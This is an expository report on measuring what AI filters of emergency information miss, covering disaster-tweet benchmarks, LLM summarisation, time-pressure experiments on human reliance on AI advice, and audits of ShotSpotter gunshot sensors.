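The organisers measured misranking by scoring each system's top 100 tweets with *nDCG*, which gives an urgent tweet less credit the further down the list it appears. In the usual version, first place earns full credit, third place half and hundredth place 15%. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. The best filters ranked tweets usefully but far from perfectly. The top entry scored 0.49 in June 2020, when the simple baseline scored 0.37, and the top entry in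 September scored 0.53.

### Why urgent messages were harder

Urgent tweets are rare, so the software has few examples to learn from. In the 2021 data, requests for rescue were the least common of the 25 message types, and "irrelevant" and "location" were the most common. Buntain and colleagues observe that assessors generally rated more common types as less important. They suggest looking for urgent messages among those that differ most from the rest, which a filter designed to remove unusual messages would discard.

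In 2020, teams could enter a version of the test with only 11 types, including the six actionable ones, but systems trained on all 25 types did better on those 11 than systems trained on the 11 alone. The strongest teams in 2021 trained one model to judge both type and priority, so that what it learned about one helped with the other. Wang and Lillis (2021) report in *UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track* that Dublin's entries, which included models of this kind, led on many measures.

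New kinds of events caused a further drop. *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020) describes the track's 2018 data as mainly earthquakes, floods and typhoons, with only two wildfires and five varied attacks. A model trained on two wildfires may learn to associate the name of a particular canyon with urgency, which would not help it rank messages about a fire elsewhere.

In September 2020, Dublin's entry scored an F1 of 0.14 on actionable tweets about COVID-19, while its entries for other crises scored 0.30 to 0.32, even though teams by then had some labelled COVID-19 tweets to train on. When choosing the top 100 tweets, the average system did no better on the pandemic than a baseline that rated every tweet low priority, although the organisers thought their change of pooling method might explain this. In the June edition, systems had been especially poor at recognising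 emerging threats, perhaps because a tweet about delayed virus testing reads very differently from one about rising water.

The labels are also uncertain. The organisers could not afford to have several people judge each tweet, so they never measured how often assessors disagreed. Assessors rated about 1% of tweets critical in earlier years, but 13% in the first 2021 edition and 9% in the second. The organisers suspect that a new method of collecting tweets explains much of the increase, though they also considered whether assessors had lowered their standards.

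Such a change can make a good filter score badly. If software trained on the older labels marked 1% of tweets critical, it could find at most about 8% of the tweets that assessors called critical in the first 2021 edition, even if it ranked every tweet correctly. Control-room staff could cause the same problem by changing what they treat as urgent without adjusting the software.

Assessors may also have different priorities from a rescue crew. In 2021 they gave pictures of damage the lowest average priority of any kind of image and weather forecasts the highest. That ranking might suit a regional emergency manager, but a rescue team outside a collapsed building would probably want pictures of the damage.

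### CrisisFACTS: from ranked tweets to a summary

Even a perfect list of urgent tweets could repeat one fact hundreds of times. Buntain and colleagues called for systems that merge repeated messages into short summaries when they closed Incident Streams. The successor track, CrisisFACTS, requires such summaries and adds other sources, since people now report disasters on many platforms and staff cannot read them all.

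*DQNC2S* (2024) describes the 2022 task. Software receives tweets, Reddit messages, Facebook posts and news articles about an event, along with about 50 questions that responders might ask. It must produce a summary for each day. The Hurricane Florence data contained 180,286 pieces of text over 15 days, or about 12,000 a day.

*Combining Deep Neural Reranking and Unsupervised Extraction for Multi-Query Focused Summarization* (2023) explains that the software first produces a list of facts for each day, each with an importance score. The summary draws on that list, so a fact can be missing from the summary because the software never extracted it or because its score was too low.

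Critical information can also be lost earlier, when the data is collected. Because Facebook restricted automated collection, *DQNC2S* left it out and reports that most other teams did too. If an elderly resident asked for help only in a neighbourhood Facebook group, even a perfect summary of the remaining sources would omit her request. The summary would look complete unless it listed the sources the software had read.

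CrisisFACTS measures missing facts through *comprehensiveness*, a form of recall. Each summary is compared with a reference list of facts and loses credit for each one it leaves out. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) gives results for ten events in the 2023 test. Average comprehensiveness across the track was 7.8%, while a system built on LLaMA, an early open language model, reached 16.0%.

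That was double the average, but it still left out about 84% of the listed facts. It scored 20.3% against an average of 7.1% on one event, but only 9.6% against 8.1% on another. Two other methods from the same team scored about 3%, but software matched their facts to the list, so their scores may not be comparable.

A summary can score low on comprehensiveness without being dangerous, because a short daily briefing has to leave out most facts, and many of them may not matter to responders. But two summaries could have the same average score even if one left out road closures and the other left out people in need of rescue. Reporting comprehensiveness separately for critical facts would show the difference, as the actionable F1 did for tweets.

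Merging repeated messages can hide an urgent report that appears only once. Suppose 400 posts say a bridge is closed and one says a family is trapped in a car underneath it. Software that treats repetition as a sign of importance will put the closure first and may omit the trapped family. Buntain and colleagues point out that a fact with little support may be either important or false. They add that false rumours tend to attract replies disputing them, so software could look for such replies before discarding a lone report. But in the first minutes, there may be no replies yet. A summary could instead show the lone report separately and mark it as unconfirmed.

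### What newer language models change

Current language models are much better than LLaMA and can process far more text at once, so they would probably miss fewer facts than the systems tested in 2023. But a high score on these events would be hard to interpret, because the tweets and labels from Incident Streams have been public for years and a model may have seen them in training.

Scores for summaries may also be inflated if the model's training data includes news coverage of the disaster. Its summary of posts about Hurricane Florence could include a correct fact that came from a news article and that it failed to find in the posts, and the score would count this as a success. In the first hours of a new hurricane, the model would have no such coverage in its training data. A fair test therefore needs events that occurred after the model's training ended, with labels that the developers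 have not seen.

*Where did you get that?* (2025) uses CrisisFACTS data to study how to trace statements in a summary back to their sources. The intended user is an analyst, such as one at the US disaster agency FEMA, writing a report on a fire or flood. Source links would help the analyst catch distortions, such as a shelter described as full in the original post but open in the summary. They would help much less with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no link to follow.

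### From public posts to calls, video and sensors

TREC's scores should not be applied to a 911 centre. Tweets are typed, so the software does not have to recognise speech. During a large disaster, several people may also post about the same blocked road, so a filter that misses one post may pass on another, whereas an emergency call about a stroke may be the only report of it. However, urgent items should be easier to find among calls, because callers usually want help and most tweets about a disaster do not ask for any.

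In Copenhagen, researchers could check the alerts against a registry of actual cardiac arrests, but TREC's labels are not ground truth because they record only how urgent a tweet seemed to assessors. A convincing false report of a gunman could earn a critical label, and software would get credit for ranking it first, even though acting on it would send police to the wrong place.

The drop in performance on new kinds of event probably applies more widely, because it does not depend on the medium. P-Flashv2 had similar trouble with the cabinet fires.

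Even the method of labelling would have to change for video and sensor data, because an assessor can read a tweet and judge whether it sounds urgent but cannot judge the urgency of a zero reading from a heat detector in that way.

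## Experiments on showing filtered information under time pressure

The TREC tests scored software without asking anyone to act on its output. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether someone in a hurry reads a summary, believes the right parts and notices the errors. One of the experiments closest to emergency work, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested AI displays for clinicians treating badly injured children. Compared with no AI, a summary of the patient's information made no clear difference to the clinicians' decisions, but a summary with a recommendation improved them.

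### Twelve simulated patients against the clock

Thirty-five surgeons, doctors and other senior clinicians from six American health systems took part online. Each judged 12 simulated patients based on real cases at a children's hospital. They heard a report, as the leader of a trauma team would, first from the ambulance crew and then from a colleague examining the child. The report lasted 90 seconds on average. A countdown clock then gave them another 30 seconds to decide which life-saving treatments the child needed. The researchers analysed two of these decisions, on blood transfusion and brain surgery.

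Three of the patients came with no AI support. For another three, a display collected the findings as the report mentioned them and highlighted the abnormal ones. The researchers call this a *synthesis*. For the other six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each of the two treatments after the report ended.

The researchers controlled the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and made 3 of each participant's 12 wrong. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. For transfusions, they judged participants' answers against the view of two physicians who had reviewed each child's records. For brain surgery, they counted whatever the hospital had done as correct, which is a weaker standard because the original surgeons could have been wrong.

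After excluding one participant who had trouble with the videos, the researchers had 816 decisions to compare.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | .33 |
| Synthesis and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | .01 |
| Synthesis and recommendation against synthesis | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | .15 |

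An odds ratio of 1.80 means that clinicians made 1.8 times as many correct decisions for each wrong one. They were right about 56% of the time without AI and between 64% and 68% of the time with recommendations, depending on when they answered. Neither display measurably changed how long they took.

Only the comparison in the middle row is statistically significant. The two AI displays did not differ significantly from each other (bottom row), so the results do not show that only recommendations work. The synthesis alone may have had a benefit too small to detect with 35 people.

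### Most answers came before the advice

The clinicians chose about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the vital signs but before the examination findings. They later changed only 11% of their first answers. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, they had answered and moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

This limited how much a recommendation could help or harm. When a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers already on the screen. When an incorrect one appeared, they abandoned only 2 of the 31 right answers. Of the 12 clinicians who had not yet answered when they saw an incorrect recommendation, six chose correctly and six did not.

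Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations (P = .47). This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that wrong advice is harmless, because only 71 decisions involved a clinician who was still working on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared.

The timing also raises a doubt about the main result. Clinicians chose some of their final answers while the report was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. Of these answers, 64% were right in the recommendation condition and 55% with the synthesis alone. Part of this gap arises because clinicians who corrected an early answer after seeing the recommendation no longer count as having answered early. But clinicians changed only 16 wrong answers to right ones after a recommendation appeared, too few to explain the whole gap. Chance may explain the rest,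 in which case the recommendations helped less than the odds ratio of 1.80 suggests.

### The part of the display that clinicians questioned least

Participants had many doubts about the recommendations. Twelve ignored the advice, some because they thought it lacked nuance or because nobody had told them how the system was trained. Others worried about relying on the system too much, or about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation that stayed on file. Few had similar doubts about the synthesis, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective".

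However, the synthesis also filtered information. It showed whether each finding was normal but left out potentially critical information that the team had not yet collected. If a child's pulse and blood pressure are normal and nobody has examined the abdomen, such a display shows two reassuring entries and no sign that the abdominal exam is missing. Another resident raised this risk, saying the synthesis might "de-emphasize information that is not given".

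Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that people may examine a synthesis less critically than a recommendation. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on what participants wrote afterwards. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations and describe none in the synthesis, so they could not compare how many errors clinicians would catch in each.

The clinicians also heard the whole report and could see a vital-signs monitor beside the display, so anyone who listened carefully could notice what the synthesis had left out. Many emergency crews lack this safeguard. An officer who reads a three-line summary in a patrol car, for example, has not heard the call. The experiment therefore gives little indication of what happens when people have only the synthesis.

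Other features of the experiment may limit how well its results apply to a fire engine or a dispatch room. All the participants worked at hospitals with the highest level of trauma care. They decided alone, at a computer, whereas members of a real trauma team talk to each other throughout. Most of the patients were also deliberately difficult cases, in which advice can help most.

### Whether advice or judgement should come first

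Three earlier experiments varied how much time participants had and when advice appeared. None included emergency staff, and the tasks were simple enough for members of the public to learn in a few minutes.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course. Before deciding, the workers saw ten facts about each student and a prediction from software. The researchers told them the software was 85% accurate, and reversed a correct prediction in 8 of the 36 test cases. Workers rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the remaining cases, they disagreed with the software about 10% of the time under either time limit. The extra time seems to have helped them use what they knew, without making them more likely to disagree with the software in general.

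The researchers explain the result by *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. They model a yes-or-no judgement as

odds of "yes" = *E*^α × *A*^β × *P*^γ

where *E* is the strength of the person's own evidence, *A* is the strength of the software's output and *P* is what the person believed beforehand. A perfectly rational person has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring on the software makes β larger.

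Suppose a dispatcher has no prior view about whether a caller's attacker is armed, so *P* is 1. The caller's words favour "unarmed" by 4 to 1 (*E* = ¼), while a software alert favours "armed" by 3 to 1 (*A* = 3). If β is 1, the odds of "armed" are 0.75 and the dispatcher leans towards "unarmed". If β is 2, the odds are 2.25 and the dispatcher accepts the alert, even though the evidence is the same.

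In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023), participants estimated counts or solved spatial problems, and saw the software's advice only after giving a first answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the study as finding that giving people less time to reconsider usually made them follow the advice less, while giving them less time before their first answer had no consistent effect.

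The two results are consistent if people in a hurry stay close to whichever answer came first, the software's or their own, and so keep its errors. The trauma clinicians, who answered before the software did, kept most of their wrong answers. The same habit may help explain why Copenhagen's call-takers made so little use of correct alerts.

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Their participants, also recruited online, chose medicines for sick aliens by following a set of rules. The software gave the best answer 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked either with no timer or with a timer and a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the timer, then with it.

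| Support | Seconds per alien | Average score | Followed wrong or inferior advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 / 44 | 66% / 51% | Not applicable |
| Advice shown first | 76 / 41 | 77% / 74% | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79 / 55 | 79% / 76% | 36% / 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first followed much more of the bad advice than people who answered before seeing it, but they were 14 seconds faster and scored about the same. Both groups did far better than people with no help. A 14-second delay matters when a caller needs CPR instructions, but it matters little when a dispatcher is ranking patients who have already waited half an hour.

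The alien task also gave no extra weight to the errors that matter most in emergencies, where missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance.

In the first experiment, the same 159 people worked both with and without the timer, and the rise in over-reliance on advice shown first was too small to be significant. After working with the timer, people continued to hurry when the researchers removed it. If emergency staff do the same, a quiet shift may not restore the careful checking that managers expect.

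### Experts and automation bias

Professional training does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

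The trauma clinicians resisted wrong advice far better. They may have been more sceptical because they had not first seen ten correct suggestions that built up their trust, and in most cases they had already committed to an answer. A dispatcher who has used the same tool for two years probably trusts it more than these clinicians trusted the advice they were given.

People may not notice that they are relying on software more than usual. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, participants' average reliance on AI advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their confidence in their own estimates hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. A survey of control room staff's confidence could miss such a change.

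Telling people that the software makes mistakes is easy but may not be enough to prevent errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified images by the proportions of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People without AI misclassified 4% of those images. With the AI, the error rate was 35% among people who had received no warning and 32% among those who had. The warning had some benefit, since the gap widened in a later phase to 24% without it and 15% with it.

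### Swedish dispatchers and real ambulances

The most direct evidence from working dispatchers is a Swedish trial of software that ranked less urgent patients when ambulances were short. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,245 of these situations. Each was randomly assigned, and in half of them the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. The dispatcher then discussed the decision with the nurses who had taken the calls. A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient later found to have the worst vital signs.

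Seeing the marker made dispatchers more likely to send the ambulance to the model's preferred patient. They did so 80.9% of the time with the marker and 54.0% without it. They were also faster with the marker, taking a median of 96 seconds to send an ambulance after pressing the button to compare patients, instead of 202, although the researchers had not planned to measure this.

Accuracy improved by less, from 62.5% to 68.3%. A random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time. The trial ended before reaching its planned size. Some vital signs were missing, so the researchers filled them in with statistical estimates. They warn that rerunning those estimates with a different random starting number can change whether the result is statistically significant.

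Dispatchers with the marker overruled it about 126 times. According to a post hoc analysis, following it every time would have raised accuracy to 72.2%, or about 26 more correct choices. Overruling the marker therefore seems to have made the results slightly worse on this measure, though the dispatchers may have known things about a patient that vital signs do not capture.

The markers' colours indicated how reliable the model was, but dispatchers followed both colours about equally often. The model was right 78.5% of the time when the marker was red and 67.4% when it was orange. Dispatchers followed red markers 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%.

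Rastogi and colleagues propose giving people more time when the software's confidence is low and less when it is high. In their second experiment, this did not improve overall performance, although it did help people reject wrong, low-confidence predictions when they could see the software's confidence. The idea works best if people outperform the software where its confidence is lowest, which the Swedish dispatchers apparently did not. Using the dispatchers' choices for orange cases and the model's for red ones would have given 71.8% accuracy, no better than following the model throughout. The proposal also leaves people the least time to check for high-confidence errors.

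### Designs that might help people catch a filter's errors

Researchers and agencies have suggested the six designs below to make human review more effective. Neither the Swedish nor the Copenhagen trial compared any of them with an alternative. Lee and colleagues' review found no other randomised trials of ambulance dispatch, so all six remain untested in such trials. The review did not cover police work, firefighting or paramedics at the scene, so the designs may have been tested there.

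Having people make a provisional decision before they see the system's output is the design with the most evidence behind it, though little of that evidence comes from emergencies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. If gains and losses in accuracy matter equally, the feedback helps overall as long as the AI is right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students.

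*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of using AI to read X-rays, one in which people saw the AI's answer at once and one in which they made their own decision first. The study does not show that deciding first was better, and Swaroop and colleagues report that the time people spent did not differ. Mastrianni and colleagues note that asking for a first decision can make people reject advice whether or not it is correct, and that users find such systems less useful.

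A provisional decision helps only if the person makes it from information that the software has not filtered. A call-taker can do this because she hears the caller, but the decision of an officer who has only the summary would still depend on the software's filtering. It may also be hard to choose when to require the decision. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed specialist dispatchers and identified three key steps in their work, with calls following complex routes between them. Requiring the decision at one fixed point could interrupt some calls and come too late in others.

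Mastrianni and colleagues propose showing which information is missing or unmeasured, so that clinicians can tell a normal finding from one that nobody has checked. The proposal responds to the gap in their own display, but they did not test it. Clinicians made about half of their first decisions before hearing the examination findings, so a line such as "abdomen not yet examined" would have been on the screen while many of them were choosing. They might have waited, which could be harmful if the child was bleeding heavily. The researchers therefore suggest also showing how long the missing information would take to get and how likely it is to change the decision.

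Software can flag missing information only if its designers made a place for it. It can show that nobody has asked about weapons or that a heat detector has stopped, but it can't show that nobody has checked for a passenger thrown from a vehicle unless they included a field for that. Crews would also learn to ignore a long list of empty fields.

**Showing why an item ranks high.** In studies from other settings, explanations sometimes reduced reliance on wrong advice and sometimes increased it, according to Mastrianni and colleagues. Swedish dispatchers could click on the marker for more details, but the trial did not compare them with dispatchers who lacked this option. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), 12 retired Dutch police officers looked at written or visual explanations of a tool that predicts crime hotspots. Serving officers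 had been hesitant to take part. Twelve people are too few to reliably compare the two formats, and choosing an area to patrol is less urgent than answering a call.

An explanation of the top item can let responders spot a false alarm, such as a weapons alert triggered by the words "glue gun". It doesn't help when a report is wrongly ranked as low as fortieth, because responders who never scroll down to the report won't ask why it ranks there.

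**One-step access to the raw feed** could help responders recover omitted information, but only if somebody opens the feed. We can't tell from the trauma experiment how often people would open it, because the full report played to everyone. Swaroop and colleagues leave open the related question of whether people under time pressure would do well with AI advice that appears only when they click for it.

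An experiment could give one group of officers an incident summary and another the same summary with a button that plays the caller's words. The researchers could remove a critical fact from some summaries, then measure how many officers found it and how much later they set off. Officers would probably use a button that jumps to the relevant ten seconds of audio more than one that opens a six-minute recording.

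Adding a second person helps more when their source of information is more separate from the first person's. Suppose any reader overlooks 20% of the critical facts on a screen. Two people who read the same summary independently would together overlook 4% of the critical facts in it and all of those the software left out. If the second person listened to the call instead and caught 80% of the critical facts, they would also catch 80% of those the software left out.

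In the Swedish trial, dispatchers conferred with nurses whether or not the marker was visible, so it could not measure what the conversations contributed. The model was also not fully independent of the nurses, because it used their notes and recorded answers. If a nurse didn't write down that a patient was confused, that information was missing from the model's input, but the nurse might still remember it when the dispatcher asked.

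A second person can also introduce errors. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation designed partly to test whether another person could sway clinicians from their first decision, potentially towards an unsafe treatment. An emergency service would need to test for this as well as find the staff.

**Letting crews set the filter.** The experiments suggest that crews' preferences are a poor guide to safety, although crews know which alerts waste their time. People tend to dislike deciding before they see advice, even though deciding first can reduce over-reliance on it. Among trauma clinicians shown the same display, 18 considered the recommendations and 12 ignored them, so one team could want several different settings.

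Swaroop and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on the software in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the people who would gain most from a slower setting may be the least likely to choose it.

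As a compromise, crews could change the order and format of most items, but a few deadly hazards, such as gas or a reported gun, would always appear. Before adopting this design, a fire service could replay recorded incidents to some crews using their own settings and to others using fixed settings, then compare how many of the hazards each group noticed before reaching the door.

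## How to find what a filter has missed

A fire service can replay recorded incidents to its crews only if someone has listed the hazards in them. No such list exists for a filter in daily use, but an agency can still find or estimate what the filter has missed. It can sample the items the filter discards, compare the filter's output with an independent record, plant test items, and run the filter alongside existing practice without showing responders the results. It can also monitor the filter for outages and investigate known failures.

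These methods reveal different errors. Gunshot sensors are a good case for comparing the methods because auditors, journalists and a police analyst have all tried to count the sensors' mistakes. The company behind the best-known system disputes most of their results.

### From a loud noise to an alert

That system is ShotSpotter, which the American company SoundThinking sells to police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) explains that the system locates a sound from the times and angles at which it reaches several microphones, which are mounted on poles and rooftops. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. Times from more microphones narrow the location to a point.

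Software then classifies the sound, and a company employee in a review centre listens to the recording. The reviewer looks at the shape of the sound wave and how many sensors picked it up, then confirms or changes the software's classification. According to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, alerts reached the police an average of 43 seconds after the sound. Most sounds never produce an alert, because the software or the reviewer dismisses them.

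The system can therefore miss a shooting at three points. The microphones may not pick it up, the software may filter it out, or the reviewer may mistake it for a firework.

### What the audits could count

Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. The report gives this as 9.1% of all alerts, but it is 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome.

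Auditors in New York sampled eight months of gunshot alerts and found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of them as shootings. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%), decided that 47 (5%) were something else, such as firecrackers, and could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

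An unconfirmed alert may still be a real gunshot, because a revolver leaves no casings on the ground and a gunman may pick up the casings from a pistol. The precision of the June alerts was therefore between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was real. Both sides of the argument tend to quote figures near the end of this range that suits them. Tuccille (2026), in *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*, cites a think-tank report that puts false-positive rates above 80% in major cities. SoundThinking has claimed an accuracy of 97%. The Chicago Reader's *Shots in the dark* (2024) explains that this figure comes from a study the company commissioned, which relied on errors that police had reported to it. An officer who finds an empty street may not think there is an error to report.

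SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that the Inspector General audited how police used the tool, not how well it works, and had incomplete data. Both points are fair. New York's police department said that later investigation might confirm more of the alerts, but it doesn't keep the records that would show whether it does. *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024) points to a week in June when shootings were up 50% on the year before. That increase is a reason to want an effective system, but it isn't evidence that ShotSpotter is effective.

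Auditors could at least list every alert, whereas a missed shot enters the records only if somebody else reports it. New York's contract nevertheless requires the company to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire, and measures this as

alerts ÷ (alerts + misses that police report).

This formula counts every alert as a real shooting and leaves out misses that nobody reported. Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 reported misses in February 2022, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90%.

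In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 reported misses, so alerts made up 88% of the total. A fairer comparison would count only confirmed shootings among both the alerts and the misses. If police confirmed between 8% and 20% of Manhattan's alerts, as they did across the city in the sampled months, the system raised alerts for only 36% to 59% of confirmed shootings.

Chicago's figures show how little New York's formula can reveal. Chicago police counted 205 misses in 2023, against 43,503 alerts. Reporters at South Side Weekly found that police had sent the company 575 emails that year about gunfire it had missed or placed in the wrong location. The formula would give a score of 99.5% using the police count and 98.7% using the number of emails. Chicago recorded roughly 3,000 outdoor shootings and reckless discharges a year in the area with sensors. If ShotSpotter had missed all of them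 and police had reported every miss, the score would still have been about 94%.

### Sampling what the filter discarded

The most direct way to look for omissions is to check a random sample of the items the filter discarded. Suppose a filter discards 10,000 items in a month, and staff check 300 of them and find none that are critical. If 1% of the discarded items were critical, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Staff can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the discarded items are critical. For a sample of *n* items with no critical ones, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

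One per cent of 10,000 is 100, so up to about 100 critical items may still be hidden. If the filter passed on 200 critical items that month, its recall could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. To lower that limit to 10, staff would have to check about 2,600 items. Monterey County's voice system closed 2,920 calls in a month. If staff listened to a random 300 of them and heard no emergency, nearly 30 emergencies could remain among the rest.

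Staff can find more misses for the same effort by checking extra items that scored just below the threshold. They still need to check some of the lowest-scoring items, because a call whose transcript omits the word "gun" may score as low as a call about a parking ticket.

Sampling works only on items the system recorded. Of Manhattan's 213 reported misses in 2022, 57 were sounds the system picked up and wrongly dismissed. An auditor who sampled the dismissed recordings could have found errors like these. The other 156 were shootings the system never detected, so there was no recording to sample.

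The auditor would also have to draw a sample quickly. The company maintains that every 30 hours it automatically deletes audio that does not lead to a confirmed gunshot, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026). This protects people whose voices the microphones may have caught. Even with a sample, a second listener may find it as hard as the first did to tell a firework from a pistol.

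### Comparing the filter with an independent record

A separate source of information can reveal shootings that left no recording. Comparing it with the recordings can also help estimate how many shootings both sources missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

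Suppose a filter finds 80 events, an independent channel finds 50, and 40 events are common to both. The filter caught 40 of the channel's 50, so its estimated recall is 80%. If its 80 events are 80% of the total, the total is

80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100.

The two sources found 90 different events between them, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

The calculation assumes that the filter is no more likely to miss an event if the channel missed it too. Fireworks may make this assumption wrong for gunshots. Suppose another 60 shootings take place on the night of 4 July. Neighbours mistake them for fireworks and don't call 911, and the company's reviewers make the same mistake. The three counts are still 80, 50 and 40, so the estimated recall is still 80%, but the true figure is 80 out of 160, or 50%. When two channels tend to miss the same events, the estimated recall is too high because the events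 that are hardest to detect appear in neither list.

The estimate can also be too low. If police arrive quickly after an alert, neighbours may not call, so fewer of the shootings that the sensors detected will appear in 911 records. A St. Louis study cited by Chicago's Inspector General found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed ShotSpotter. A Detroit study described by Michigan Public also found that the system deterred people from reporting gunshots.

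The record used to check a filter must not depend on that filter. If officers found shell casings only because an alert from the filter sent them to the street, counting that shooting as ground truth would make the filter appear to miss a smaller share of shootings than it does. Analysts can use a third source, such as hospital records of gunshot wounds, to check whether the alerts and the record overlap more than independent sources would.

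Calls to 911 are independent enough but leave out most gunfire. The University of Virginia's *Shots in the Dark* describes research in Washington, D.C., that found one 911 report for every eight incidents the sensors recorded. Some of those incidents may have been false alerts, but people also fail to report shootings with victims. *17-minute search for shooting victim renews questions about mayor's ShotSpotter decision* (Hecke, 2026) describes one in Chicago in August 2026, almost two years after the city switched its sensors off. Officers who happened to be nearby heard shots at about 3:37am and found a man on the ground five minutes later, but nobody had called 911.

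Shootings with victims are the easiest to check, because the wounded are usually taken to a hospital and the dead to a morgue. Scott DeDore, an analyst in one Chicago police district, logged these shootings for nine months from October 2017 and noted whether ShotSpotter had raised an alert. Type Investigations (2024), working with South Side Weekly, matched alerts to city crime data and also obtained a police spreadsheet on the same question. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024), from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University, makes a similar comparison.

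| Source | Shootings compared | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| DeDore's log, 2017–18 | 135 with victims, one Chicago district | 47% |
| Wilson Center for Science and Justice, 12-month pilot | 52 with victims, Durham | 50% |
| Chicago police spreadsheet, 2023–24 | All with victims in the covered area | 59% |
| Type Investigations, 2023–24 | Outdoor shootings with victims, Chicago | 70% |
| Type Investigations, 2023–24 | As above, plus reckless discharges | 78% |

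ShotSpotter is not designed to detect indoor shots, so indoor shootings may have lowered the figures from DeDore and the police. Type Investigations left out shootings indoors and in vehicles, but it matched generously, accepting any alert within half a mile and one hour of a shooting. Chicago had more than 70,000 alerts in those 20 months over about 100 square miles. If they were spread evenly, an unrelated alert would fall inside that window about 4% of the time, or 7% if the window covers an hour both before and after the shooting. On a busy summer night it would happen more often.

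The company's lawyer called the data behind the Chicago analysis "highly selective and misleading". The lawyer also said that the police had never found the company in breach of its contract, even though the city would have gained financially from doing so. That argument would be stronger if the police had a reliable count of misses.

The comparison also provides evidence in the sensors' favour. Of the 122 alerts that New York's police confirmed in June 2023, 33 had no matching 911 call, so a system with modest recall can still add shootings that nobody else reports. It is unclear how many lives this saves. Police records obtained by Type Investigations list 498 gunshot victims whom Chicago officers helped after an alert between December 2020 and May 2024, and for only 30 of them was there no 911 call. A police report covering 2021 to 2024 puts the number without a call at 103.

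### Planting items with a known answer

Airport security has long used planted items to test screeners. Software inserts the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener a message saying it was a test. Managers know how many threats they planted, so they can calculate the share that screeners missed. The tests also keep screeners looking for weapons, which they almost never see in real bags. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

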